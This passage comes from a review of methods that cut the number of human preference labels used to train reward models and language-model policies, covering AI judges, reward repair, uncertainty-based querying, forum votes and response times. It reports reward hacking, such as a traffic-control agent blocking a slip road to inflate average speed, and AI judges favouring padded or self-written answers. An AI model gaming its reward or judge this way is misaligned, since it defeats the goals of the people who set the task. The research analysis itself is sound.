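Models made most of the target labels in both preference datasets, although Frankel and colleagues call the labels human. UltraFeedback's preferences come from scores that GPT-4 gave to the responses. The Skywork dataset includes human ratings from HelpSteer2, but most of its pairs come from collections in which language models wrote the responses and a reward model ranked them.

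The DPO experiment therefore shows that 2,900 labels derived from GPT-4's scores can replace 17,400 of the same kind, but it does not show that the same reduction is possible with human labels. The number of labels needed could differ with people, who probably contradict themselves and one another more often than a single model contradicts itself. A cheap judge may also favor the same kinds of responses as the model behind the target labels, which would make its errors look smaller than they are.

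One of the tests does use human preferences. Frankel and colleagues took the reward models trained with 5% of the Skywork labels and 10% flips, and scored them on the human-preference part of PPE, a separate benchmark. ABC-Align scored 0.650, PP-SSL 0.623, naive pooling 0.598 and the labelled-only baseline 0.569. The methods ranked in the same order as before, so those that agreed better with the models' labels also agreed better with people. But Frankel and colleagues ran this test with only one number of target labels, so it can't show how many target labels the cheap labels saved.

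### Designed biases in text

Xia and colleagues tested debiased DPO against judges with deliberate biases on three tasks:

- For completing film reviews in a positive tone, the judge favoured the first response listed when two were close.
- For summarising posts, it favoured longer summaries.
- For dialogue, it favoured responses that it would have been likely to write itself.

A separate sentiment model supplied the target labels for film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two tasks, so no person took part. These labels made up 20% of the data. The judges agreed with them on 63% to 67% of pairs. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting model for film reviews and against a response from the dataset for the other tasks. The model that supplied the target labels for a task also decided the wins.

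| Task | Naive pooling | Debiased DPO | Target labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

Debiasing closed 55% of the gap between naive pooling and full target labelling for film reviews, 29% for summaries and 35% for dialogue. Each result comes from a single trained policy, and the 1.9-point margin of error on the dialogue win rates excludes differences between training runs.

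For summaries, Xia and colleagues also varied how many of a fixed pool of 14,764 prompts had target labels. Debiased DPO won 73.4% of comparisons with target labels on 10% of the prompts, while naive pooling won 72.5% with 30%. Correcting the bias therefore required about 2,950 fewer target labels than pooling, a reduction of about two-thirds. GPT-6 Luna, a second judge that had no role in training, rated the two policies within half a point of each other.

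The comparison shows that a developer who has already decided to use biased AI labels should correct them. It doesn't show whether using them saves any target labels, because the experiment didn't include a model trained on target labels alone. With judges that were wrong on more than a third of pairs, the pooled model may even have been worse than such a model.

The second method, DIPO, gave less consistent results. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-6 Luna, fell from 68.2% with 5% of the target labels to 63.5% with 30%. With 20% of the target labels, adding a separate term for them raised the win rate from 69.8% to 75.8%, as judged by Haiku. But Xia and colleagues point out that this term also halves the effective penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which may explain some of the gain.

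Debiased DPO can use weights to adjust for differences between the models that wrote the responses. Estimating these weights raised its win rate by only 0.6 points, less than the margin of error. DIPO did worse when its weights could range more widely, which fits the earlier warning that a few pairs with large weights can dominate the correction.

### Human labels for images

Pham and colleagues tested debiased DPO with real human labels. They drew 5,000 pairs of images from each of two public datasets, Pick-a-Pic v2 and HPDv2. Of each 5,000, they kept the human labels on 1,250 pairs and used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes images and text, to label the other 3,750. The table gives the scores of two image generators, SD1.5 and the larger SDXL, on PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image.

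| Training labels | Pick-a-Pic, SD1.5 | Pick-a-Pic, SDXL | HPDv2, SD1.5 | HPDv2, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 | 21.61 | 22.48 |
| Human and AI, naive pooling | 21.71 | 22.61 | 21.69 | 22.52 |
| Human and AI, debiased | 21.91 | 22.83 | 21.71 | 22.55 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 | 21.61 | 22.53 |

On Pick-a-Pic, debiased training with 1,250 human labels matched ordinary DPO with 5,000, a 75% reduction by this measure. For SD1.5, naive pooling did worse than using the 1,250 human labels alone, so the AI labels helped only with the correction. On HPDv2, the AI labels agreed with people more often (93% against 83%), which left less bias to correct. Quadrupling the human labels also barely changed the PickScore on HPDv2, so those results are of little use for estimating how many fewer labels the method needs.

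Other measures are less favourable to the debiased SD1.5 model. Of the five models compared, it scored highest on 22.4% of Pick-a-Pic prompts under ImageReward, another automatic scorer, while the model trained on 5,000 human labels scored highest on 26.9%.

In a blind test, about 20 people compared around 800 pairs of generated images for each pairing of models. Leaving out ties, they preferred the debiased model to the naively pooled one in 57.3% of judgements of visual quality and 54.1% of judgements of general preference. They preferred the model trained on 5,000 human labels to the debiased one in 53.7% and 54.0% of these judgements respectively, so the debiased model was probably a little worse. The raters did not compare the debiased model with the one trained on 1,250 human labels alone, so the test doesn't measure how much the AI labels contributed.

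The count of 1,250 human labels also excludes the large collection of human preferences that PickScore was trained on, and Pham and colleagues used PickScore to select the 5,000 pairs. When they repeated the main comparison on 5,000 randomly chosen pairs, debiasing still beat naive pooling.

With 1,250 human labels, the debiased model improved slightly as the number of AI-labelled pairs rose to 38,800, but was worse at 98,800. Naive pooling peaked at 8,800 pairs and then fell further. However, the added pairs were also of lower quality, and the model trained on human labels alone also got worse, so the decline doesn't show how much harm the AI labels did.

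### Repairing a hand-written reward

In control tasks, the cheap signal is often a hand-written reward, which scores every situation but may be badly wrong in some. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps such a reward and adds a correction learned from comparisons. In one task, a program controls self-driving cars on a motorway, and the hand-written reward is the average speed of traffic. The program learns to block the slip road with its cars so that no others can join and slow the traffic.

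The method, preference-based reward repair, also needs a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It repeats four steps:

1. It trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It records runs from this policy and from the reference policy.
3. A labeller compares pairs of runs, one from each policy.
4. It fits the correction to all the comparisons so far.

Two penalties keep the correction small. One discourages changing the rewards of runs that the hand-written reward already ranked correctly. The other discourages changing the preferred run's reward when the ranking was wrong. Suppose the hand-written reward gives 10 to a run with a blocked slip road and 6 to ordinary driving, and the labeller prefers ordinary driving. The correction could raise the 6 or lower the 10. The second penalty favours lowering the 10, on the assumption that hand-written rewards usually fail by scoring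 some unforeseen behaviour too highly. Both penalties fade over time in case this assumption is wrong.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and a small grid world in which a program waters tomatoes. After two updates, it outperformed every baseline on three tasks and matched the best on traffic control. By the end, it matched or beat every baseline on all four tasks. The baselines included learning a reward from scratch, so repairing a reward took substantially fewer comparisons to produce a good policy.

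The hand-written reward alone did not produce this saving. An earlier method, residual reward modelling, also learned a correction to the same reward, but it collected comparisons of the runs on which its predictions were least certain. It did worse, even after many comparisons. Adding the two penalties made it perform equally well only on traffic control. Comparing the current policy with a reference policy was therefore important to the saving, because it exposed the behaviour that needed correcting.

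Most of the reference policies came from human demonstrations or real-world decisions, which also take effort to collect. The method still matched or beat the baselines when its reference policy was randomly initialised.

The experiments simulated all the preferences by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the simulator's true reward for whole runs. A person would struggle to compare two runs in the insulin task, where each has 5,760 steps. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that a variant of their method has the same bound on its total shortfall as an earlier method, up to a constant factor, so the theory doesn't establish a saving either.

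### Asking only about uncertain pairs

A cheap source can also label most pairs and pass the difficult ones to a more reliable labeller. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robot arms in a method called ROVED. The cheap source is a small model that measures how well an image matches a phrase such as "open the door". It scores every frame of two short recordings and picks the recording with the higher total.

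ROVED then calculates the usual reward-model loss on each cheap label, using the reward model it is training. The loss is 0.11 if that model gives the cheap label's choice a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50%, and 3.0 at 5%. ROVED keeps labels with low losses and reverses those with very high ones. It sends as many of the pairs in between as the budget allows to an "oracle", the trusted labeller. The oracle's answers train the reward model and also adapt the cheap source to the robot's surroundings.

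On Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, ROVED used 50% to 80% fewer oracle answers than PEBBLE, which relies entirely on the oracle, and performed as well or better. Once adapted, the cheap signal also worked on related tasks, which raised the total reduction in oracle answers to between 75% and 90%.

These figures count answers from an oracle, which Ghosh and colleagues use to mean either a person or a large vision-language model. Experiments on Meta-World commonly use the simulator's own reward as the oracle, which gives much more consistent answers than people do. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier method with a similar design on the same collection of tasks. That method assigns the uncertain cases to human annotators.

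The filter handles random noise better than systematic bias. Suppose the cheap source always prefers recordings in which the robot's hand is near the door, even if the door stays shut. A reward model trained mostly on its labels will learn the same preference, so its predictions will match the source's mistakes. The program will then treat those labels as reliable and never send them to the oracle. Sending the oracle a small random sample of the confident labels would reveal this problem but reduce the saving.

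### How designed errors differ from real ones

When researchers design the errors themselves, they can change the amount or kind of error while keeping everything else the same. Pham and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic dataset. Debiasing beat naive pooling at every error rate they tried, and its advantage was larger when the cheap labels consistently favoured animated images over realistic ones than when the errors were random. The theory predicts this difference, because the correction removes systematic bias.

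The kind of error mattered even when the error rate was the same. With labels flipped at random on half the pairs, debiased training scored 21.65, below the 21.76 from human labels alone. Labels from CLIP, an older model for matching images and text, also agreed with people only half the time, but debiased training scored almost as well with them as with labels from the much better Qwen2.5-VL. This is probably because CLIP's mistakes, unlike random flips, follow patterns in the images, so a network can learn from the corrected pairs where else CLIP is wrong.

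Real judges probably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, whereas random flips are equally common on easy and close ones. Suppose half of all pairs are easy and half are close, and a judge agrees with people on 98% of the easy pairs and 62% of the close ones. Its overall agreement is 80%, the same as with 20% random flips. On close pairs, about 3 labels with 20% random flips provide as much information as one clean label. It would take about 17 of the judge's labels if its errors on those pairs were random, and no number would be enough if they were systematic. An experiment with random flips can therefore greatly overstate the saving on close pairs, where a learner most needs information.

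## Experiments with real people and real cheap signals

Real AI judges and forum voters make errors that researchers didn't design, and real people contradict themselves and one another more than a simulated labeller does. Experiments with human data show that cheap signals can still help. Few of these experiments measure how many human labels the signals save, because researchers rarely train the labelled-only baseline on increasing numbers of labels.

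### AI labels in place of human ones

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, replaced all the human training labels with AI labels. The human labels came from public datasets, with about 92,000 comparisons of summaries and more than 40,000 each for helpful and harmless dialogue. For each dataset, they trained one reward model on the human labels and another on labels for the same pairs from PaLM 2 L, a large language model from Google. They used each reward model to train a much smaller language model, and human raters judged its answers.

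| Task and measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins against the starting model | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins against the starting model | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons with the policy trained on human labels, the policy trained on AI labels won 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and raters tend to prefer longer summaries. Lee and colleagues estimate that at equal length the two policies would beat the starting model 59% and 61% of the time, so length accounts for more than half of their lead.

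The policies trained on AI labels still depended on some human labels. For each task, the researchers tried about ten prompts for the judge and chose the one whose labels best matched human labels on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs. The best prompt raised agreement by less than three percentage points over the simplest one, so skipping this step would probably have made little difference.

AI labels produced less accurate reward models but equally good policies. For helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted 67.8% of new human choices, compared with 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. Labels from the smallest PaLM 2 model, a much weaker judge, matched human choices on only 62.7% of summary pairs, yet the policy trained on them beat the starting model 68% of the time, not significantly below the 71% for the stronger judge. When the small model scored summaries directly during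 training, without a reward model in between, raters preferred the resulting policy to the one trained through a reward model in 60% of comparisons. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because a reward model becomes outdated as the policy's answers change.

This experiment does not show how many human labels the judge saved, because the policies trained on human labels always used the full datasets. If 10,000 comparisons of summaries would have produced as good a policy as 92,000 did, the judge saved only 10,000. A policy trained on both human and AI labels won 71% of comparisons with the starting model, against 74% for one trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. Adding AI labels is more likely to help when human labels are scarce, but the researchers did not test that case.

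*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer comparison, made while testing another method. It used DPO to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on labels from either people or GPT-4o. Another AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on 4,000 test prompts. For summaries, the trained model won 59.2% of comparisons with GPT-4o's labels and 59.4% with about 93,000 human labels. For dialogue, it won 49.2% with GPT-4o's labels and 51.0% with 161,000 human labels. Neither kind of label clearly improved the dialogue model, so the dialogue result can't show that the two kinds are equally good.

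### When a test is too small to find a difference

A test that finds no difference between two policies shows they are equally good only if it was large enough to detect a difference. Lee and colleagues asked raters to compare 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and found no significant difference between human and AI labels. With 70 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about 12 points. If one policy truly won 55% of the time, a test of this size would miss the difference about seven times in eight.

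It takes about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, and about 4,900 for a win rate of 52%. The researchers' main evaluation used about 2,000 sets of answers, with three raters for each, but split them among several tasks and policies. If 500 sets went to one comparison, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points, counting each set once rather than once per rater.

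In the DPO experiment by Frankel and colleagues, six times as many labels raised accuracy by only four points. Accuracy and win rate are different measures, but if win rate rises as slowly, a test with a 4-point margin of error can't reliably distinguish a policy trained on 15,000 labels from one trained on 90,000. Before claiming equal quality, a developer should decide how large a loss would be acceptable and collect enough comparisons to rule out a larger one. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points takes about 2,400 comparisons.

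### How often AI judges agree with people

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so an AI judge's rate of agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. The table also includes Lee and colleagues' figures for summaries, though their figure for agreement between people comes from an earlier study.

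| Data | Judge | Judge and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, without ties | GPT-4 | 85% | 81% |
| MT-Bench, with ties | GPT-4 | 66% | 63% |
| Summaries | PaLM 2 L | 78% | 73–77% |

The first row leaves out many of the difficult cases. Zheng and colleagues showed each pair to GPT-4 twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and counted the pair as a tie if the verdict changed. Leaving out ties removed 36% of the votes used to compare GPT-4 with people. The figure for summaries probably overstates the judge's agreement with people too, because Lee and colleagues measured it only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident. PaLM 2 L's agreement was lower on dialogue, at 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

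GPT-4's four-point lead on MT-Bench is less than two standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Even a real lead would not mean that GPT-4 judges better than people. If about 89% of people prefer the same answer in each pair, two random people agree 81% of the time, but a judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random person 89% of the time. If opinion is more divided on some pairs than on others, and two random people still agree 81% of the time overall, the best possible judge scores below 89%.

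Average agreement also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was much better. A policy in training usually produces pairs of similar quality, so the lower figure is a better estimate of how often GPT-4's labels for those pairs would match people's.

GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are old models, and newer judges are probably more accurate on questions with a right answer. On ten mathematics questions, each shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. This fell to 3 of 20 when it first solved the problem separately and then saw its own solution while judging. On matters of taste, judges have less room to improve because people disagree with each other. In more recent image experiments by Pham and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL agreed with people on 83% and 93%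 of pairs in the two datasets, but the number of labels a judge saves does not depend on agreement alone.

### Scoring a policy with the judge that labelled its data

An AI judge can overrate a policy that was trained on the same judge's labels. The policy learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly, including outputs it overrates by mistake, and the same mistakes then raise the policy's score in the evaluation.

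A test of padded answers by Zheng and colleagues shows how this could happen. They took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of each list, with no new information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. A policy trained on GPT-3.5's labels could therefore learn to repeat itself, and GPT-3.5 would rate the repetition as an improvement.

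A final judge from another company may still prefer padded answers, since Claude-v1 preferred them as often as GPT-3.5 did. Using one does reduce the risk that a judge favours its own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues consider their data too limited to establish that judges prefer their own answers.

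Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by using human raters. Xu and colleagues avoided part of it by using Claude to score policies trained on GPT-4o's labels, and they asked Claude to favour concise answers. A developer who can't afford a full human evaluation can have people compare a random sample of the final answers and use the results to correct the judge's win rate, as in the debiasing methods described earlier.

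### Sending people the doubtful pairs

People's labels may be worth more if an AI judge handles the easy pairs. Xu and colleagues' method, RLTHF, uses a reward model to find the labels that are most likely to be wrong:

1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs in a random quarter of the dataset.
2. A reward model trains on these labels, and the program ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label.
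3. The program reverses the labels at the very bottom of the ranking, and people label the pairs just above them.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, together with the AI labels that the previous reward model clearly agreed with.
5. After several rounds, the last reward model labels the whole dataset, and a policy trains on the result with DPO.

People labeled about 1,600 dialogue pairs per round. In total, they gave about 9,700 labels for dialogue (6% of the dataset) and about 6,500 for summaries (7%). The table shows how often Claude preferred each policy's answers to the starting model's.

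| Training labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF with 6–7% human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All "human" labels, as corrected by a reward model | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, uncorrected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

On these figures, RLTHF did better than full human labelling with at least 93% fewer labels. However, Xu and colleagues had changed some of the "human" labels used in the experiment. They trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed each label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They treated the corrected labels as the truth throughout, including when RLTHF needed a human label.

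After this correction, every label matched the prediction of a single reward model, so the labels were perfectly consistent even on doubtful pairs, where real people disagree most. Xu and colleagues defend the correction by arguing that the public datasets contain many mistakes, and that people would make fewer mistakes if they had fewer pairs to label. This is plausible, and training on the corrected labels did produce better policies. But the experiment doesn't show how RLTHF performs when people label the difficult pairs themselves.

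Xu and colleagues say RLTHF did better than full labelling because it removes noisy labels. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because a reward model had already cleaned the labels that the full baseline used. The lead is also only about two standard errors on each dataset, and those errors don't include differences between training runs.

Choosing which pairs people label accounts for only part of RLTHF's advantage over random labelling. In a version that started from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy on dialogue from 75.0% to 87.7%. When the method neither repeated human labels nor filtered AI labels, accuracy reached only 75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels. The random-labelling baseline just mixed human labels with GPT-4o's. A fairer test of selection would also repeat the random human labels and filter the AI labels.

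The experiment also lacks a baseline trained only on the same 9,700 or 6,500 human labels, so it doesn't show how much GPT-4o's labels contributed. Like the robot-arm method that sends uncertain pairs to an oracle, RLTHF can miss a systematic bias that its reward model has learned from the AI labels. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the confident labels, covering fewer than 0.1% of the pairs. For the dialogue data, that is at most 161 pairs, which is enough to reveal whether GPT-4o's labels are badly wrong but probably not enough to reveal a modest bias.

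### Pretraining on votes

In 2021, Askell and colleagues pretrained reward models on votes from sites such as StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, before training them on human comparisons collected for the purpose. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in these early experiments, this pretraining made learning from small sets of about 5,000 human comparisons more efficient. But the tests covered only data similar to the training data.

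Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to 15 million pairs from StackExchange. Each pair contains two answers to the same question, and the answer with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) counts as the preferred one. The researchers trained each reward model on these pairs and then on one of three preference datasets. The table shows how often the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, predicted users' choices on Chatbot Arena, adjusted for length and formatting.

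| Preference dataset | Pairs | Without votes | With votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% |

The votes helped in all three cases, but the results don't show how many labels they saved. Although 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs with votes did better than 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs without them, the HelpSteer2 pairs did almost as well as the UltraFeedback pairs even without votes. The two datasets also differ in quality and content, and GPT-4 rather than people supplied UltraFeedback's preferences. To measure a saving, researchers could train on random subsets of HelpSteer2 with and without the votes.

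Pretraining on the votes helped more on some tests that have correct answers, especially when the later training used few labels. On a test of judging code, it raised accuracy from 60.8% to 69.3% with HelpSteer2, but only from 72.2% to 73.5% with RLHFlow.

Before the further training, more votes kept improving the largest model's performance on tests with right answers, but performance on subjective preferences soon levelled off or got worse. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because the model and the test labels came to differ on style. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. It relied less on length as training continued, while some of the people and AI judges who labelled the tests still favoured longer answers.

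Accuracy also depends on the source of the votes. A smaller model trained on 800,000 pairs from a single forum predicted 62.8% of Chatbot Arena choices with StackExchange votes, 60.2% with Quora votes and 55.1% with Reddit votes. Votes from StackExchange's mathematics board alone did about as well, at 62.9%, despite their narrow subject matter.

Wang and colleagues also trained a chatbot with the pretrained reward model, which raised its scores on five in-house tests by 1 to 8 points. In these tests, which follow the method of the Arena Hard benchmark, an AI model compares the answers. The evidence that votes improve the chatbot therefore comes from AI judges, unlike the evidence that votes improve predictions, which comes from people.

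### Timing people's choices

Response times add information to a human label and require no extra work from the person. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The shop can learn little from the choices alone about which products customers dislike most, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one.

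The drift-diffusion model described at the start makes it possible to calculate how much the times are worth. If g is the strength of the preference, and an evenly matched pair takes one unit of time on average, the model gives

P(better option chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2g)) and average decision time = tanh(g) / g.

For pairs with equally strong preferences, the variance formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time* then give the share of comparisons that timing saves when estimating g with a large sample:

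| Better option chosen | Average decision time | Comparisons saved |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.99 | 3% |
| 73% | 0.93 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.73 | 51% |
| 98% | 0.49 | 84% |

Timing therefore saves most on lopsided pairs, although this matters less if the learner only has to rank the options. *Preference Learning with Response Time* uses these times in two steps. The learner first makes a rough estimate r₀ of the reward gap and predicts the average decision time t for each pair. It then fits the final reward gap r by minimising the average of

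(Y − (T − t) × r₀ − r × t)²,

where Y is 1 if the person chose the first option and −1 otherwise, and T is the recorded decision time.

Suppose the rough gap r₀ is 1 and the predicted time t is 0.76. If the person chooses the first option after 0.40 units, the gap that best fits this single answer is 1.8. If the same choice takes 1.20 units, the best-fitting gap is 0.74. Small errors in r₀ and t have little effect on the formula's result, which matters because the learner has to estimate both from the same kind of data.

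*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found a gain from using response times, but the learner was trained on simulated answers. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated new answers from the fitted model. In all three datasets, a learner that used choices and times misidentified the best option less often than one that used only choices, given the same total answering time. Limiting the total time is a fairer test than limiting the number of questions, because close pairs take longer to answer. The simulated participant's fitted preferences determined which option was best, rather than a person or an AI judge.

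The image experiment in *Preference Learning with Response Time* was further from real behaviour. It used real prompts and images from Pick-a-Pic, but simulated both choices and response times from rewards given by PickScore, an automatic scorer. Learning from both gave a lower error than learning from choices alone. This shows that the method works with a neural network when the data follow the drift-diffusion model exactly, but not that real raters' times follow it closely enough for the method to work.

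Real response times also include time spent looking at or reading the options. In the simulations based on real participants, using total response time instead of decision time made little difference, but the simulations assumed that this extra time was the same for every question. With text, reading time can vary from one pair to the next. Crowd workers may also stop paying attention, so a slow answer could mean a close choice or a distracted worker. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* suggests using eye-tracking to filter out unreliable times, but this would add to the cost of a signal that is attractive mainly because it is almost free.

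## What published training recipes show

Developers have published how many human comparisons and AI-generated labels they used to train many language models. This evidence is observational, because each developer built its system one way and did not rebuild it with fewer labels. But it covers whole systems at full scale, which few experiments do.

### InstructGPT's rankings

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 33,207 training prompts for the reward model. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt and between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs in total.

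Pairs from one ranking are not independent labels, so 33,207 is the more meaningful count. Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from each prompt together as a single training example solved the problem.

The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose labels it was trained on, which is about how often two contractors agreed with each other (72.6%). At that rate of agreement, a perfect predictor could be right up to 84% of the time, so the reward model may have had room to improve. Its accuracy fell to 69.6% for contractors whose labels it had not seen, and more labels from the original contractors might not close that gap.

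### Llama 2's weekly batches

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected far more labels for its chat model: 1,418,091 human comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between responses from two versions of the model, and said how strongly they preferred their choice. The researchers also used public datasets with about 1.5 million pairs, including a million from StackExchange. They saw no harm from this data and kept it, but this does not show that it reduced the number of labels Meta needed to collect.

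As the batches arrived, Touvron and colleagues trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of data. Accuracy rose with model size and the number of labels, and it had not levelled off by the end. They took this to mean that more labels would help.

Each new batch probably reduced the estimation error less than its size suggests. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the second had 17,072, which quadrupled the total. Under the square-root law, that would halve the error. The last batch had 249,356 comparisons but raised the total by only 21%, which would reduce the error by about 9%.

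The curve also combines the effect of more labels with the effect of different ones. Later batches contained responses from better chat models, harder prompts and longer conversations. Touvron and colleagues wanted labels for the newer responses because a reward model can quickly become less accurate when the chat model's responses change. The total of 1.4 million therefore depends partly on how many times Meta updated the chat model. Training on random subsets of the full dataset would have isolated the effect of the number of labels.

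Meta's final helpfulness reward model was right on 63.2% of Meta's helpfulness test pairs. That figure isn't comparable with InstructGPT's 72.4%, which was reached with far fewer labels, because accuracy depends heavily on which pairs are in the test. Meta's model was right on 80.7% of pairs where annotators called one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they were unsure or saw a negligible difference. These close pairs became much more common as the chat model improved.

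GPT-4, which had not been trained on Meta's labels, matched the annotators on 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs and 58.1% of the safety pairs. Meta's specialised reward models reached 63.2% and 64.5%. For these close pairs, GPT-4 in 2023 was a poor substitute for a model trained on human labels.

### AI labels for harmlessness only

Anthropic replaced one category of human label entirely. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a preference model, their name for a reward model, on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. To make each AI label, the program

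1. took a prompt designed to provoke a harmful answer and generated two responses;
2. drew one of 16 written principles at random, such as choosing what a wise and ethical person would say;
3. asked a language model which response fitted the principle better;
4. recorded the probability that the model gave to each choice.

Recording the judge's probabilities worked much better than recording only the winner. If the judge gives one response a 60% chance of being better, the label then reflects that uncertainty.

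People still wrote the principles, 42,496 of the provocative prompts and a few worked examples for the judge. They also made about 18,400 comparisons to evaluate the trained models, and these comparisons are not included in the training counts. An AI judge could have provided the helpfulness labels too. Bai and colleagues removed human labels only for harmlessness because they wanted to test the method there, so their choice is not evidence that training for helpfulness needs human labels.

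Crowd workers judged the model trained on AI labels more harmless than one trained on human harmlessness labels. However, the workers who made the human labels had followed older instructions to pick the more harmless response, which probably rewarded evasive answers. Under the new test's instructions, workers favoured responses that explained the objection over equally harmless ones that avoided the question. The AI labels followed principles closer to these new instructions, so part of their advantage may come from a better description of the goal.

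Another benefit, which label counts don't measure, is that a developer who changes the goal can edit the principles and run the judge again. With human labels, the developer may have to replace those made under the old instructions.

AI labels are cheap, so developers can make many more of them than they would have bought from people. The 182,831 AI labels therefore did not necessarily replace the same number of human ones. Anthropic's public set of human harmlessness comparisons, which Touvron and colleagues used for Llama 2, has only 43,966.

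### Human-checked labels as a guide

In a more recent recipe, people check a small share of the data and AI judges use their answers to label the rest. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, started from 40 million public preference pairs, over 99% of which contained text written by language models. The first stage had eight rounds, each with four steps:

1. Annotators check some pairs and decide the final label for each.
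2. A reward model trains on AI-labelled pairs, and the program tests it on the human-checked ones.
3. For each pair that the reward model gets wrong, the program finds up to eight similar pairs among the unchecked data. It finds fewer when the model is right, and fewest when it is also confident.
4. Several language models label these new pairs, after seeing similar human-checked pairs as examples.

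The second stage used no new human labels. The researchers trained another reward model only on the human-checked pairs and used it to help filter the remaining data. They kept 26 million pairs in total.

Liu and colleagues say that people fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, or under 2% of the final data. Their staffing figures suggest a much lower number, roughly 80,000 to 120,000, since a team of fewer than 20 people made 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. At the reported cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per label, 100,000 labels would cost $10,000 to $70,000.

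The human labels made a large difference. After eight rounds, the reward model averaged 83.0 on a set of benchmarks with human guidance and 74.5 without it. The guided version scored 77.0 after one round, which the unguided version never reached. The unguided version probably benefited from some human labels itself, because it filtered its data with a reward model from the main pipeline. This test shows that human guidance helped, but not whether 20,000 checked pairs would have done as well as 100,000.

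The human labels in this recipe also involved AI help, because annotators could use search engines and chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude, as long as they made the final decision. In a separate test, labels made with the full set of tools and guidelines raised the reward model's score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.4 points for labels that people made from the conversation and the two responses alone. Some of the same chatbots also served as judges, so the judges and annotators may make the same mistakes, which comparing their answers would not reveal.

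Liu and colleagues trained one reward model on each of about 40 existing datasets. The model trained on 100,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena predicted new Arena votes most accurately, at 69.4%, but scored below average across all the benchmarks, many of which use labels from AI models or automatic checks. The data mixture with the best average score may therefore not be the best for predicting people's choices.

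### Recipes from 2025 and 2026

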